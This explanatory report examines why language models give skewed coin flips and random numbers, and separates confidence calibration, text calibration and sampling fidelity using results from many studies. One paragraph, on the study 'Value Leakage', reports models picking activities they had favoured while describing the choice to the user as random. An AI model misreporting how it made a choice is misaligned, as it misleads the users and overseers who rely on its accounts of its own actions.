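# Coin Flips, Random Numbers and the Calibration of Language Models

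## How a language model comes to answer "heads"

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People sometimes ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to flip a coin or pick a random number. The models do this worse than a coin or a die would, because they answer "heads" far too often and keep picking the same few numbers. Many researchers call this poor calibration, which loosely means that a model's probabilities don't match the right ones. Others think the word doesn't fit here, because nobody needs a chatbot to flip coins.

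Anyone can reproduce the basic case by typing "Flip a coin" in a new conversation, writing down the answer, and repeating this in another new conversation. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, did this at least 100 times per model. Meta's Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 flips they collected at ordinary settings. When they asked for a fair coin at the usual setting, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered heads 89% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 81%. People who imagine a coin flip choose heads about 80% of the time, so Qwen was roughly as biased as a person and the other two models were more biased. The wording of the request doesn't explain the bias, because every model in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) leaned towards heads across 50 different phrasings.

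A language model's software makes a random draw for nearly every word it prints, though it would be natural to guess that it contains no randomness.

### Tokens and the random draw

Language models read and write tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, "Heads" is a single token, while "Tails" is two, "T" and "ails".

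Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The model's own computation ends with these probabilities, which are called the next-token distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sampling step is external to the model. Ordinary software picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next distribution.

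*Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* (AI Singapore, 2025) gives these numbers for a prompt that asked GPT-4o to flip a coin and return only "Heads" or "Tails". Ten separate requests produced nine heads and one tails. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten flips only about once in 93 tries. The sampling worked properly, but it drew from a next-token distribution that gave "Heads" a probability of 96.3% and "T", the start of "Tails", 3.7%. The other eighteen tokens listed, among them "Sure" and "Certainly", shared about a thousandth of one percent.

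(The 96.3% is not perfectly stable. Over 10,000 identical requests the probability of "Heads" took 42 different values, between 85.2% and 98.9%, and no setting available to the user removed the variation. None of the values was anywhere near 50%.)

### Temperature

Users who want more variety usually turn up the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by some number before the softmax. Its effect is easiest to see with an invented model that has only two tokens, "heads" with a logit of 2 and "tails" with a logit of 0. At temperature T, the probability of heads is

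e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(0/T))

| Temperature | Logits after division | Odds of heads to tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 0 | 54.6 to 1 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 7.39 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% |

At temperature 1, a hundred fresh conversations will give about 88 heads. The count might be 84 or 92, and nobody can tell beforehand which conversations will give tails, so each answer is random. Heads is still more common because the model samples from a distribution that favors it, just as a loaded die gives random rolls but favors one face.

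Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, and halving it squares them. Higher temperatures therefore push the invented coin towards 50%, but no finite temperature gets it there. Only equal logits would make it fair, and then it would be fair at every temperature above zero. (At zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the software simply takes the token with the highest probability.)

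Raising the temperature also makes irrelevant tokens more likely. The gap between the logits of "Heads" and "T" in the GPT-4o example is 3.25, so bringing the two to 60:40 would require a temperature of about 8. At that temperature "Sure", which started out more than 200,000 times less likely than "Heads", would have almost a third of the weight of "T". GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 180,000 tokens, and the irrelevant ones together would almost certainly far outweigh both "Heads" and "T". Above a temperature of 1.5, Van Koevering and Kleinberg's models produced so much random text that the researchers could not find a coin flip in it. At 1.5, Llama 3 still answered heads 97% of the time.

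### Base models and post-trained models

The draw follows the probabilities set by the logits, so the skew must come from the logits, which the model learns to produce during training. Developers train a language model in two broad stages.

In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, does not reliably follow instructions. Given the words "Flip a coin", it may continue with the rest of a board game's rules, or with a second exercise from a maths worksheet, because such text often follows those words.

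In the second stage, developers train the base model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers until it follows instructions. The result is a post-trained model, as is nearly every chatbot the public uses. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) measured one benefit of this training. They gave models sentences about someone reaching blindly into a bag of coloured marbles, cut off just before the colour was named. The base version of one small Llama model put only 38% of its probability on the two colours in the bag and the rest on other continuations. The post-trained version, which also got an instruction, put 80% on the two colours.

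The second stage can, however, make the probabilities of the valid answers less even. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 3, an openly published model, for a random digit. The base version gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the post-trained version gave "3" a probability of 69%. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same tendency when they compared one base model with four post-trained versions of it, which strongly favored 7. Results for "language models" in general can therefore mislead if they don't specify whether the models were base or post-trained.

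### Separate requests and long lists

How experimenters collect the flips also matters. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests for a single random number, and also one request for 1,000 numbers in the same response.

The calls are independent because the model has no access to its earlier answers. Each call starts from the same text, so apart from the small variation described above, each answer is drawn from the same distribution. If that distribution gives heads a 96% probability, the thousandth call also has a 96% chance of returning heads, whatever the first 999 returned. Collecting more answers measures the skew more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

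When a language model writes a list, it predicts each result from the text so far, including the results it has already written. After four heads, it becomes more likely to write tails. This can correct the totals while leaving the order far from random. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for lists of 20 flips, more than 94% of the lists began with heads. Yet most models' lists were close to half heads overall, closer than lists of real flips usually are, because the models switched between heads and tails too often. West and Potts found something similar in lists of ten whole numbers from 0 to 10. A random list of that kind most often contains three repeats, but the post-trained models most often produced none.

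The two methods can give very different scores. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical test to check each model's output against 15 standard probability distributions. The median model passed for 7% of the distributions when it wrote its samples in a list, but ten of the eleven models passed for none when each sample came from an independent call.

Both methods have counterparts in ordinary use. When a thousand people each ask a chatbot for one coin flip, they make independent calls, whereas one person who types "again" in the same conversation is building a list.

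### Two places to find a probability

So far, "the model's probability" has meant the probability of a token. Some providers let programmers read this probability as a natural logarithm, or "logprob". GPT-4o's logprob for "Heads" was −0.038, so the probability was e^(−0.038), or about 0.963.

A provider may report probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. One answer can also appear in several forms, so Lovering and colleagues added together the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the versions with a space in front. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder to measure, because they may already have chosen a digit in that reasoning. The probability of the final token then shows only that the model is copying its own conclusion, so Gu and colleagues switched the reasoning off. Many newer models offer no token probabilities, and according to Kensho's *Language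 Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up by Lovering's group, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 supply them only with reasoning turned off. When the probabilities are unavailable, researchers have to estimate them by making many independent calls and counting the answers.

A model can also give a stated probability, which is one it writes in its reply. If a user asks, "What is the chance that a fair coin lands heads?", the model will write "50%". This number also comes out of next-token distributions, but it describes the coin rather than the model's next token, and the two probabilities can differ widely. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 to flip a fair coin and reply with only the result. The token "heads" had a probability of 0.999. When they asked the same model in conversation about the chances in such scenarios, it described them correctly.

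A model's written account of how it picked an answer is less reliable than its account of the odds. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to choose at random between two leisure activities, as a tiebreaker for an undecided user. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to choose activities they had rated more highly in a separate conversation, but they mostly described the choice as random.

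GPT-4.1 gives two numbers for the coin, 0.999 and 50%, and researchers disagree about what the first one shows. Lovering and colleagues start from the "normative assumption" that where a text implies certain probabilities, the model's token probabilities should match them. For a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, red should get 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. They grant that a single user may never notice, but argue that a model that recommends the same restaurant to everyone in a city harms the hundreds of others that are equally good. Toney-Wails and Wails also hold that a model asked for a coin flip is trustworthy only if its outputs follow the coin's true odds. The opposing view is that calibration is about whether the model's probability judgements turn out right on the questions people actually ask it, so a skewed coin is no evidence either way. Its defenders can point to *Trained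 on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which found that, chiefly in base models, the share of repeated samples that agreed on an answer was often a good guide to how likely that answer was to be correct. Zhao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues care about the coin for a different reason. They treat random drawing as an ability that some jobs require, such as spreading the correct answers of an exam evenly over A, B, C and D, or choosing which server to inspect while an attacker watches for a pattern.

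## Three properties that are called calibration

Part of the disagreement is about the word "calibration", which researchers use for at least three properties of a language model. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. Text calibration is how closely the probabilities it gives to possible continuations match how often they occur in text like its training data. Sampling fidelity is how closely the frequencies of its answers, over many separate requests, match a target distribution such as 50/50. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, even when both are measured on the same coin.

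### Confidence calibration

The usual example is a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recount in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the statistician Philip Dawid set a strict standard for such forecasts in 1982. Among the days with a forecast of 30%, it should rain on about 30%, and the same should hold for every other forecast. With answers in place of days, the condition is

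P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

The condition applies to a whole collection of answers, and it differs from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

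The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. For each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

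Here is an invented example with two bins of ten answers each.

| Average confidence | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The model is underconfident when it gives 60% and overconfident when it gives 90%.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If all twenty answers went into one bin, the average confidence and the share correct (15 of 20) would both be 0.75, so the ECE would be zero. The ECE also depends on the number of answers. Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely get exactly six of the first ten and nine of the second ten right, and its ECE in this test would average about 0.095. The 0.10 in the example is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. With a thousand answers in each bin, a perfectly calibrated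 model's ECE would average about 0.01, and a score of 0.10 would be evidence of miscalibration.

A model can also bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the model with the constant 0.7 does. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), distinguishes this model from one that gives 1 to all its right answers and 0 to all its wrong ones. Both have an ECE of zero, but the constant model has a Brier score of 0.21 and the other model has a score of 0.

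To compute any of these scores, researchers need a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right, which usually comes from an answer key. The confidence can be a token probability or a stated probability, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. They warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated probabilities are not, or the reverse.

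### Text calibration

A base model learns to predict text, so one can also check its probabilities against text. Among all the occasions on which the model gives some token a probability of q, that token should come next in a share q of them:

P(the token comes next | predicted probability of the token = q) = q

*Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to every token in the vocabulary, not only the most likely one, because sampling can pick any of them.

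Base models acquire this property, as far as they have it, because the first stage of training minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.01.

Suppose, for illustration, that people's text continues "I flipped a coin and got" with "heads" 80% of the time and "tails" 20% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of p then has an average loss of

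L(p) = −0.8 ln(p) − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

| Probability given to heads | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.85 | 0.509 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 |

The slope of this curve is −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.8. Raising the probability of heads from 0.80 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.01 when the text has heads, but raises it from 1.6 to 4.6 when the text has tails. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 0.8 from either side. Guo and colleagues state the general result that the expected log loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for each input. Here the true probabilities are those of the text, so a model that gave heads the fair 50% would have a higher loss than one that copied people's preference for heads.

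No real model reaches the minimum for every possible context, but Kalai and colleagues assume much less. Suppose the texts that a model each gives more than some threshold probability receive 70% of its probability together but make up only 60% of the training text. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the rest up to compensate, would then lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes under this rescaling at a rate equal to the gap, here 0.10. Once training has reached a point where such simple adjustments no longer help, the gap must be close to zero.

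This test is fairly easy to pass. It uses a single threshold, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass it despite having learned nothing about language. The argument also covers only models trained on log loss, so it does not apply after developers have trained a model further on ratings of its answers.

Testing text calibration takes a lot of text. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer. They could not check each token separately, so they pooled tokens with similar probabilities and applied the ECE formula to the pools. By this measure, the calibration of Baichuan-2 7B, a Chinese open model, kept improving throughout training.

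A pooled score can hide a large error in one particular context, such as a coin flip. Checking a single context requires many continuations of the same words, which ordinary text rarely contains. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) uses the answers of many people who continued the same passage, and compares their distribution with the model's. It also shows that counting only the most popular human answer as correct gives misleading scores. Scored that way on the first token of each answer, the model had an ECE of 0.14, while two reference distributions estimated from people's own answers had 0.50 and 0.40. This is probably because people's answers were spread out, and an ECE with one correct answer counts that spread as underconfidence.

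Text calibration requires a model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is right about the world. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions earlier research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Such a model may match its text very well. Text calibration and confidence calibration coincide only where the text that follows a question is usually the correct answer, as in a collection of solved exam papers.

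### Sampling fidelity

Nobody can mark a single coin flip as right or wrong. Arabi, Smith and Yadav point out in *Sample What You Say* (2026) that every outcome the target allows is a valid draw, and that sampling fidelity depends on how often each one comes up. Testing it therefore requires a target distribution and either many independent calls or direct access to the model's token probabilities, but no answer key.

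The usual measure is the total variation distance. If P(x) is the share of calls in which the model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the share in the target, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that with two outcomes, it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of heads, |p₁ − p₂|. A model that answers heads 85% of the time is 0.35 away from a fair coin.

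Even a perfect random number generator will score above zero, because a limited number of draws almost never reproduces the target exactly. After 200 flips of a fair coin, the expected distance is about 0.03. After 200 fair draws of a whole number from 1 to 100, it is about 0.27, since many numbers will not come up at all and others will come up four or five times. A raw score of 0.27 would therefore be very bad for a coin, even though a perfect sampler would be expected to get it on the numbers. Arabi and colleagues subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws, usually 500. They call the remainder the "excess TV", and the further it is above zero, the worse the model has done.

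Total variation distance treats all wrong answers alike, which is a drawback when the answers are numbers. Suppose the target is a random whole number from 1 to 10. A model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 10 both have a total variation distance of 0.9, but the numbers in the target are on average 2.5 away from 5 and 4.5 away from 10. These averages are the models' Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

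Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, compute it from 1,000 independent calls per prompt. They sort the N valid numbers from smallest to largest, pair each with the value at the same rank in the target, and average the differences:

W₁ = (1/N) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − F⁻¹((i − 0.5)/N)|

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest number the model gave, and F⁻¹ gives the value below which a given share of the target distribution lies. To test whether a model spreads an exam's correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, they return to total variation distance, because D is no further from A than B is.

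Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. Lovering and colleagues also report a Wasserstein distance, but the values they print for their two-colour marble problems equal the straight-line distance between the two pairs of probabilities, which is √2 times the total variation distance. On that scale, the coin with 85% heads would score about 0.49 instead of 0.35.

### One coin, measured three ways

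A hypothetical model answers "heads" in 85% of calls when asked to flip a fair coin. In text written by people, "heads" follows such a request 80% of the time. When asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, the model writes "50%". These numbers are illustrative, but GPT-4o did answer heads in 85% of 200 calls in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026).

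| What the model does | Compared with | Gap | Property concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers heads in 85% of calls | 80% heads in people's text | 0.05 | Text calibration |
| Answers heads in 85% of calls | 50% heads from a fair coin | 0.35 | Sampling fidelity |
| States the chance of heads as 50% | A true chance of 50% | 0 | Confidence calibration, as one item among many |

The model answers heads about as often as the text does, but far more or less often than a fair coin would, and it is right about the chance of heads. Changing how often it answers heads can't close both gaps, because the text is itself 0.30 away from a fair coin. A model that matched the text exactly would still be that far from a fair coin, and one that answered heads half the time would predict the text worse.

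The zero in the last row reflects a correct answer to one question, which doesn't establish that the model has good confidence calibration. A model that answered "50%" to every question about chances would also get the coin right, but it would be wrong about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Asking about a thousand fair coins would not help much, since this would only test the model at a confidence of 50%, on a fact it could have learned from any textbook. A proper test needs many questions on which the model gives different probabilities, such as 10%, 70% and 95%, and a record of how each one turned out.

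Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* includes the set of test questions in its formal definition, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and miscalibrated on mathematics. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without the set of questions it applies to.

The 85% can be read as a failure of confidence calibration, which probably explains some of the confusion. If we treat it as the model's confidence that a coin will land heads, that confidence is too high by 0.35, because fair coins land heads only half the time. The total variation distance is also 0.35, but it measures something different.

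Wagner and Abend call this reading a "category error". They distinguish three distributions that can arise from one coin. In their example, the coin is biased towards heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text about the coin should follow the text, including whatever habits people have when they write about coins. A model that guesses the next flip should say heads every time, which makes it right 60% of the time. If it said heads in only 60% of its guesses, it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that reports the probability should write "60%". Always guessing heads is therefore compatible with assigning heads a 60% probability. More generally, they argue that well-calibrated confidence of p in an answer does not mean that the model should give that answer with frequency p.

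Their argument works best for questions with a correct answer. Someone who asks for a coin flip may not want the best guess, and with a fair coin there isn't one, since heads and tails are equally likely to be right. Wagner and Abend accept that a request like "choose a random number" calls for a random choice. For such cases, they suggest that the model write out the distribution so nobody has to rely on the model's own draws.

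### What papers mean by the word

Lovering and colleagues call a model calibrated if its token probabilities match the numbers in the prompt, as with the bag of marbles. This is what this report calls sampling fidelity, except that they use token probabilities instead of repeated draws and take the target from the prompt. They mention research on confidence and accuracy as related work but keep their definition separate from it. Their conclusion that models are "poorly calibrated" is about marbles and intervals, and they did not measure how often models answer factual questions correctly.

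Baldelli and colleagues are more explicit. They write that they use calibration "in a distributional sense", to mean a match between output probabilities and a target distribution, not the calibration of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a model is unsure what year a treaty was signed, and more information could remove it. A model that draws from a stated bell curve doesn't lack such knowledge, because the prompt contains everything it needs.

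Liu and colleagues use "token-level calibration" for what this report calls text calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use "calibration" for the match between confidence and correctness. Each of these papers defines its term and is consistent, but readers can go wrong by applying a conclusion from one paper to another because both use the same word. For example, skewed coin flips don't prove that a model's 90% confidence in a medical answer is too high.

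### Semantic calibration

One form of confidence calibration does use repeated draws, and so connects the two properties that the coin example separates. It addresses a difficulty in measuring a model's confidence in longer answers. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one of these strings is a poor measure of how strongly the model favours Paris, because the model divides its probability among many wordings.

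*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* solves this by grouping answers by meaning. The researchers send the model the same question 50 times at temperature 1, and use a set of rules or a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer. The share of responses with meaning k estimates

π(k) = Σ p(z | question), summed over all responses z with meaning k

The semantic confidence is the largest of these shares. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the semantic confidence is 0.70, and the model's answer counts as correct if Paris is correct. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 0.70, and likewise for every other level.

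Like a test of sampling fidelity, this procedure counts the answers in independent calls. It compares the counts with the share of questions that the model gets right, whereas a coin-flip test compares them with 50/50. Semantic calibration is not defined for the request "flip a coin", which has no correct answer, so a model could be semantically calibrated on trivia and still answer heads every time.

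Nobody trains base models to make the spread of their answers match their accuracy, so it would be surprising if this property appeared by accident. The proposed explanation extends the argument about log loss from single tokens to meanings. If a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, one could lower its log loss by moving some probability from every wording of that answer to the other answers. The researchers also prove the converse, so a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment whose size depends only on the semantic confidence would lower its loss on those questions.

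Applying this theorem to real models takes two further steps, which have only partial proofs. The first is the assumption that training on log loss removes any error the model could easily learn to correct. The second is an account of when such a correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less common it may have to change the probability of its first word, before the rest of the wording is determined. It can do this only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. It does not need to be able to identify the correct answer.

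This condition implies that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. A model may not be calibrated when it reasons at length before answering, since it often can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. It may also not be calibrated after training that rewards good answers, because the argument depends on log loss. If a model learned to give its single best guess every time, as Wagner and Abend think it should when accuracy is the goal, all its responses to a question would have the same meaning, and its semantic confidence would be 100% on every question, including the ones it gets wrong.

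## What models do when asked for random draws

Most experiments behind the claim that language models are badly calibrated measure sampling fidelity, so each needs a target distribution. Some researchers ask for a random number and assume that every number should be equally likely. Others write the exact probabilities into the prompt, which makes it harder to argue that a model did what it was asked when its draws don't match the target.

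### Favourite numbers

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make several kinds of "uniform random" choice, meaning that every option should be equally likely. They made 200 independent calls for each kind, at temperature 1.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Share in a fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
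| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

The total variation distance from a fair draw is at least the gap between the last two columns, so it is at least 0.77 for numbers up to 100 and 0.87 for numbers up to 10. For the coin it is 0.35, out of a possible maximum of 0.5. GPT-4o also gave decimals between 0 and 1 that clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform draw.

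The skew doesn't depend on one particular number. When the researchers added "Do not pick 42", GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families had their own most common answers between 1 and 100: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

Models agree more closely on short ranges. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared the most common answers in 33 combinations of post-trained model and test condition. Between 1 and 5, the most common answer was 3 in 30 combinations, and between 1 and 10 it was 7 in 28. Between 1 and 100, 42 was the top answer most often, but 73 came first in six combinations, 47 in two and 37 in one. The paper also found that post-training made all 15 usable base models less uniform.

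Newer models show the same habits. *Bongard* (2026) put 18 questions about fair chances to eight chat models, 40 times each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick all answered "heads" 40 times out of 40, which a fair coin would do about once in a trillion sets of 40 flips. Seven of the eight models rolled a 7 on a ten-sided die at least 95% of the time.

A lottery ticket gives a model far more options, since there are almost 14 million ways to choose six numbers from 1 to 49. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked each of six models for about 200 tickets, using four wordings. Only about one in 700 sets of 200 random tickets would contain a repeat, but the models each produced between 8 and 93 different tickets. GPT-5.6 Luna produced only 8, and 101 of its 200 answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. The most common ticket from both Gemini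 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 was 7, 14, 23, 31, 42, 48.

Any one of these tickets looks random. The numbers are well spread out, and each model's average was between 24.4 and 27.0, close to the 25 expected from a fair draw. The repetition is visible only when tickets from separate conversations are compared. It also depended on the prompt's wording. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of answers when asked for "random numbers", but in 72% when asked for lottery numbers. Żatuchin did not check whether the providers were returning stored answers to repeated prompts, which would also produce duplicates.

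### Marbles in a bag

Lovering and colleagues took their targets from numbers in the prompt. They tested twelve models on about 200,000 problems, most of them about bags of marbles in two colours, like the bag with 98 blue and 99 red. In a second set, for example, lightning strikes one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. In a third, someone samples a whole number from an interval such as 2 to 4.

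The researchers asked the models to continue the sentence, then recorded the token probabilities of the valid words. For one-token answers at temperature 1, these probabilities nearly equal the frequencies over many draws.

An unfinished sentence about a marble doesn't ask for a random choice, so one might object that either colour is a good continuation. This objection is weaker for the post-trained models, because the researchers instructed them to match the numbers in the context.

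The researchers compared the models with some very simple strategies. Lower scores are better, and 0 is a perfect match.

| Strategy or model | Marbles | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger count | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random assignment | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Everything on the larger count | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Everything on the first option | 0.71 | 0.71 |

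GPT-4o's score of 0.40 on the marbles means its probability for a colour was off by about 28 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5 had the best score of the twelve models and Yi-1.5-34B had the worst. None of the twelve models beat random assignment on the marbles or the word problems, and only one did on the intervals.

A model can pay attention to the counts, favour the right colour every time, and still lose to the random strategy by being too extreme. The random strategy draws two numbers between 0 and 1 and passes them through a softmax, which always gives each colour between 27% and 73% of the probability. It therefore avoids the large error that the models made most often, which was putting nearly all the probability on one colour. On the word problems, some of the GPT models put only about half of their probability on the valid words, so part of their error there comes from probability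 on other continuations.

The models were extreme in different ways. The GPT models and the larger Gemma model tended to favour whichever colour had more marbles, while others often favoured the first or second colour mentioned, whatever the counts. GPT-4o-mini did both, depending on the colours. It favoured purple in all 100 test problems that mentioned purple before white, including the 50 in which purple was rarer, but favoured the more common colour in 99 of the 100 that mentioned white first.

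In the follow-up by Kensho, Lovering's group tested several models on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, always favoured the larger count, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first option. GPT-4o, the oldest large model in the comparison, still had the best score.

### Probabilities written into the prompt

The clearest requests specify the probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six recent models to choose one of two letters with a given probability, such as 1/4, and the other letter otherwise. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100, and started a new conversation for every choice. The prompt contained no story, opponent or reward.

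When the two letters had unequal probabilities, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the more likely letter in all 960 calls. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 calls. A model that followed the instructions would have chosen it about 166 times.

Always choosing the likelier option is the best strategy for guessing an outcome, as in Wagner and Abend's example of the biased coin. The prompt here instead asked for a choice with specified probabilities, and the models treated a 2/3 chance and a 99/100 chance in the same way.

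Zhao and colleagues asked models for draws from standard distributions, giving each distribution's name and parameters. For example, they asked for exactly one random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their 15 targets ranged from a weighted coin to distributions little known outside statistics. A perfect sampler would fail their statistical test about 1% of the time.

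When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, GPT-4o did best, passing for six distributions, including the three simplest. In independent calls, only one model passed for any distribution, the weighted coin, which should give one outcome 70% of the time. Eight of the other models were between 0.27 and 0.32 away from the correct distribution for that coin, about as far as a model that always gave the likelier outcome, which would be 0.30 away.

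With 1,000 draws, the test for the weighted coin can detect an error of about four percentage points, so a model could fail it with only a small error. The distances show that most errors were not small. For a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the models' Wasserstein distances in independent calls ranged from 0.15 to 0.51, while a perfect sampler would score about 0.01. Three of the eleven models scored above 0.25, the distance for a model that always answers 0.5.

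Gu and colleagues ran similar tests with 1,024 independent calls per target, asking models to sample from a uniform set of digits, a uniform interval or a bell curve. They report p-values, the probability that a correct sampler would produce results at least as far from the target. For two Qwen3 models and two Gemini models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, every p-value was below 10⁻⁴¹. Bad luck therefore can't explain the results, but p-values don't measure how large the errors are.

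### Order, temperature and reasoning

Some of the skew comes from an option's position in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models preferred "up". When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models tended towards "left" and "right". The third option was among the favourites both times.

Averaging over the order of the options can make a skewed model look fair. In Foster's 50/50 condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the letter named in the instruction 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when the prompt listed it second. The two errors happened to cancel because Foster used both orders equally often. A user who always sends the same prompt would get one of the two skews.

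Raising the temperature spread the answers out but did not produce the target distributions. Gu and colleagues varied it between 0 and 2 for Qwen3 models, along with two settings that exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. Their highest p-value for a bell curve was 7 in 100 million. When they raised the temperature to 10, the models frequently failed to answer in the requested format and produced extremely large numbers more often. Foster varied the temperature for three open models, and at every setting their choices differed significantly from at least five of the nine stated probabilities.

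Reasoning doesn't remove the skew, even though a model could use it to work out what a random choice requires. The evidence is mixed on whether it makes the skew better or worse. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 was skewed with reasoning on, and that with reasoning off it gave only 42 when they asked for a number from 1 to 100. But in Foster's task, Qwen3.8's average error doubled from 9 to 18 percentage points when it reasoned first, because it then chose the likelier letter every time.

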